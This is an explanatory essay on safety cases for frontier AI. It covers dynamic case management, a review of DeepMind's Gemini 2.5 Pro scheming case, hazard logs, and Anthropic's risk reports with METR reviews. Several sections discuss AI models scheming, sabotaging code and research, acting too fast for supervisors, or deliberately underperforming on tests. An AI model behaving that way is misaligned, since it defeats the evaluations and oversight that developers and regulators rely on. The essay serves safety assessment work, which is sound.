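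There is also no agreed list of hazards. Some researchers consider only catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that this leaves out harms such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users. Considering only catastrophes also makes it unclear when a fault becomes a hazard, because a model with a badly specified goal has the same fault whether the result is trivial or disastrous. Railway engineers avoid this problem by recording the hazard first and grading its severity afterwards.

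Finally, the capabilities change as developers retrain models and connect them to new tools. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control these updates or even hear about them. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, it cannot freeze the configuration it assessed. Yet at most a tenth of the studies in the review connected safety claims to monitoring after release.

### Methods for a case that keeps changing

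Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a dynamic safety case management system for frontier models in 2024. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the system links claims to the current state of the model and partly automates revisions to the safety case. It combines safety performance indicators with checkable arguments, which alert engineers when they no longer match the records behind them. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability.

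Suppose a developer claims that its model solves fewer than 20% of a set of difficult security tasks. When the developer releases a second version, the software can flag the claim because the test results are still from the first. If the second version solves 13 of 50 tasks (26%), it breaches the indicator's 20% limit. Solving 8 of 50 (16%) would be within the limit but only weak evidence for the claim, because the true rate could be as high as 27% at 95% confidence.

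These checks can miss a change that has no version number. Users may find a better way to instruct the first model or give it better tools, and the old test result then understates what the model can do. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests from time to time even if the model stays the same.

Lee and colleagues' own contribution, published in January 2026, is a set of templates with standard kinds of claim, argument and evidence. They combine these into four patterns for problems that often arise with AI:

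| Pattern | Problem | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | People discover new risks only through testing | Controls are in place, and each risk found has an explanation, a remedy and a new test |
| Marginal risk | There is no correct answer to measure against | The system is no worse than an accepted alternative |
| Continuous evolution | The model, its data and its tools keep changing | The update followed a controlled process, test results did not get worse, and indicators are within their limits |
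| Thresholds | Several limits apply and may conflict | The system meets them, and there are reasons for the order of priority |

In the continuous-evolution pattern, each piece of evidence has a date and a link to earlier versions. The fixed limits on the indicators guard against practical drift, which a comparison with only the previous release would miss. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and each update adds 0.2 percentage points, too little to count as significant, the rate reaches 3% after ten updates.

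The researchers tried the marginal-risk pattern on a pilot system in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, two people gave inconsistent scores 3.0% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% for a person and the AI. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

The evidence for this is weak. A difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 bids is less than one bid. The acceptance limit was 5%, so a system noticeably worse than two people could also have passed. Agreement is also not the same as accuracy, since a person and a model can give a bad bid the same high score.

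Lee and colleagues acknowledge that continuously updated safety cases would need tools, standards and trusted data feeds that do not yet exist at the scale of frontier AI. They also say that test results are hard to reproduce and that countries' rules differ. Their templates do not cover how to produce test results, so a developer could fill in every part correctly and still rely on a poor test.

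### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances and can use that knowledge.
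2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests designed to measure them.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows without DeepMind having to prove that the model's goals are good. The argument therefore depends on whether severe harm requires both abilities and whether the tests can show that the model lacks one of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had not worked on safety cases before. They used Assurance 2.0, which has strict rules about unresolved doubts.

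The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down any concerns, so that they would not influence one another. Two of them checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team also built its own model of the system, looked for ways it could cause harm, assessed the evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against the safety case.

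They worked from public material. DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. It does not appear to have published a reply.

The reviewers praised the clear main claim, the thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. They found DeepMind unusually open about the safety case's structure, its reliance on test results and some of its weaknesses. DeepMind had already identified many of the doubts the reviewers listed, such as the possibility that an AI could act too fast for people to supervise it.

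### What the reviewers found missing

| Subject | What DeepMind published | What the reviewers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| System | Tests of the model, and a general description of human oversight | A description of the whole system, including tools, memory, permissions, monitors and the people who can stop it |
| Setting | "Internal deployment" | Which teams would use the model, and for what |
| Harm | "Severe harm", without a definition | A threshold, and a reason for choosing it |
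| Hazards | Written accounts of three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions | A hazard log with causes, consequences and severity, and an argument that the list is complete |
| Validity | "Immediate successors" within four months | Measurable conditions that would trigger a new assessment |

The missing description of the system directly affects the main argument. The reviewers model an AI agent in use as 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model. Instructions, stored memory and tools could give an agent information that the language model would not have worked out alone, and so supply some of the situational awareness that the tests found lacking.

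A related DeepMind paper leaves it to society to set the exact threshold for severe harm. The reviewers could not assess the claim without a threshold, so they set one at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the first premise, which DeepMind supported partly by claiming that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents and neither required stealth, so they refute the general claim about people under oversight but are weaker evidence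 of how much stealth deliberate scheming would require.

The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. A model can fail a test and still have the ability being tested. This model might have done better with different tools, or it might have deliberately underperformed, and DeepMind had not ruled this out.

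The four-month limit was informal, and the model's developer had reasons to improve the model in ways that could make the safety case obsolete. Planning, understanding people and situational awareness all make a model more useful, so developers try to improve them, but they also contribute to the abilities that DeepMind relied on the model not having. A developer making such an argument should specify in advance which test result would invalidate it.

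### How much the review shows

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or published it as research. DeepMind's later safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the safety case was a research paper, several of the gaps are less serious. DeepMind may also have had a hazard log that it did not publish.

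The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter any bias among its developers. They showed that the published argument was incomplete, but did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm. They suggest that the gaps reflect the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind.

Many of the concerns were apparent on first reading, especially to the more experienced members. A regulator in regular contact with the developer could therefore have asked for the missing documents in the first week or two and saved much of the four person-months.

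In August 2026 the lead reviewers and new colleagues considered how a customer might use such a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The company would need a safety case for the AI model as a component, much as a train builder needs evidence from the supplier of an interlock. Frontier developers do not currently offer such safety cases. The company would also have to consider the agent's code in robots it has already sold, because withdrawing the agent would not remove it.

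The same paper raises the problem that AI can now produce a plausible safety case that nobody involved understands. It proposes a written statement of what the decision-maker does and does not understand, supported by tests of whether that person can explain, predict and challenge the argument. Such a check might have exposed the adviser who signed off the Nimrod work without reading it. The researchers have designed the tests, but nobody has taken them yet.

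### Hazard logs for AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) traces similar gaps to the way AI researchers adopted safety cases. Much of the early work consists of arguments, made after training, that tests found nothing dangerous. Engineers also test aircraft engines, but they consider them safe largely because of decisions made throughout their design. The paper argues that AI developers should start with hazards, keep a log of them and use them to derive safety requirements, from the first design decisions until they retire the model.

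In one example, the hazard is that a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from such large amounts of training data, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguards for when this fails. They record each step and the remaining risk, and a named risk owner either accepts that risk or asks for more work.

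A hazard record for a coding agent might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent can put a faulty change into a live payment service |
| Possible causes | A mistake by the agent, deliberate sabotage, or an employee who gives it too much access |
| Safety requirement | No change shall reach more than 1% of customers before an hour of monitoring |
| Controls and owners | Human review (payments team), limited access (security team), gradual release (operations team) |
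| Evidence | A trial in which reviewers looked for faults planted in the agent's changes |
| Open question | Will reviewers still find the faults if the agent submits ten times as many changes? |
| Reasons to reassess | A new model, new tools or a heavier review workload |

This record covers accidents as well as scheming, so it would still be useful even if tests proved that the model could not scheme. It also gives the company something specific to check when its supplier updates the model.

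The requirements are harder to write than the hazards because AI developers have few agreed standards from which to derive a target failure rate, whereas a railway engineer can take one from a regulation. The 1% figure in the table would therefore need its own justification.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers already do part of this work. Companies release system cards with their models, describing each model's tests, risks and safeguards, and these cards contain much of the information needed for a hazard log. But a system card usually describes one model at one date, while an entry in a hazard log continues from release to release, so a reader can see whether anyone answered a question raised last year.

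Some AI safety researchers doubt the whole approach. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the objection in principle, but their example only outlines an argument about two hazards, and they have not tried this approach on a model in development.

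### Keeping risk reports current

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest existing documents to a safety case that a developer maintains. In a 2025 pilot report, the company argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It also applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

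In 2026 reviewers could influence the reports before Anthropic finished revising them. METR (2026) reviewed the February and revised March versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. It did the same for the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The risk report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its conclusions did not extend to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

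The next risk report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, covered February to July. A security blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also revised its view of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. A hazard log would list the classifiers as a control with an owner, and regular checks that they were running everywhere they should be might have revealed the gap sooner.

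Publishing such findings has value even when they are embarrassing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first, but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic was disclosing a lot of new information it could have withheld.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic also wrote in the August report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic could soon need to revise this claim.

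In a dynamic safety case, this claim would have an indicator for the pace of research and would reopen if the speed-up reached a factor of two. Choosing the indicator would be hard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

Company policies and European rules now require some updates to these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google's promise to update its safety framework at least once a year, or sooner if Google has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that the company is not following it. This duty covers the general policy, so it does not by itself keep the evidence about each model up to date.

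The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary and deals with individual models. Companies that sign its safety chapter report to the EU's AI Office on models that could pose large-scale risks. They have to justify accepting the risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is close to what the reviewers found missing from DeepMind's safety case.

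A company that has signed must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident, has materially undermined the justification. It must finish the update before releasing a changed model that requires one. It must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The company is usually the first to know whether such grounds exist, and outsiders may see little of the evidence. The company can narrow that gap by giving an outside reviewer more access. Anthropic, for example, gave METR an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6.
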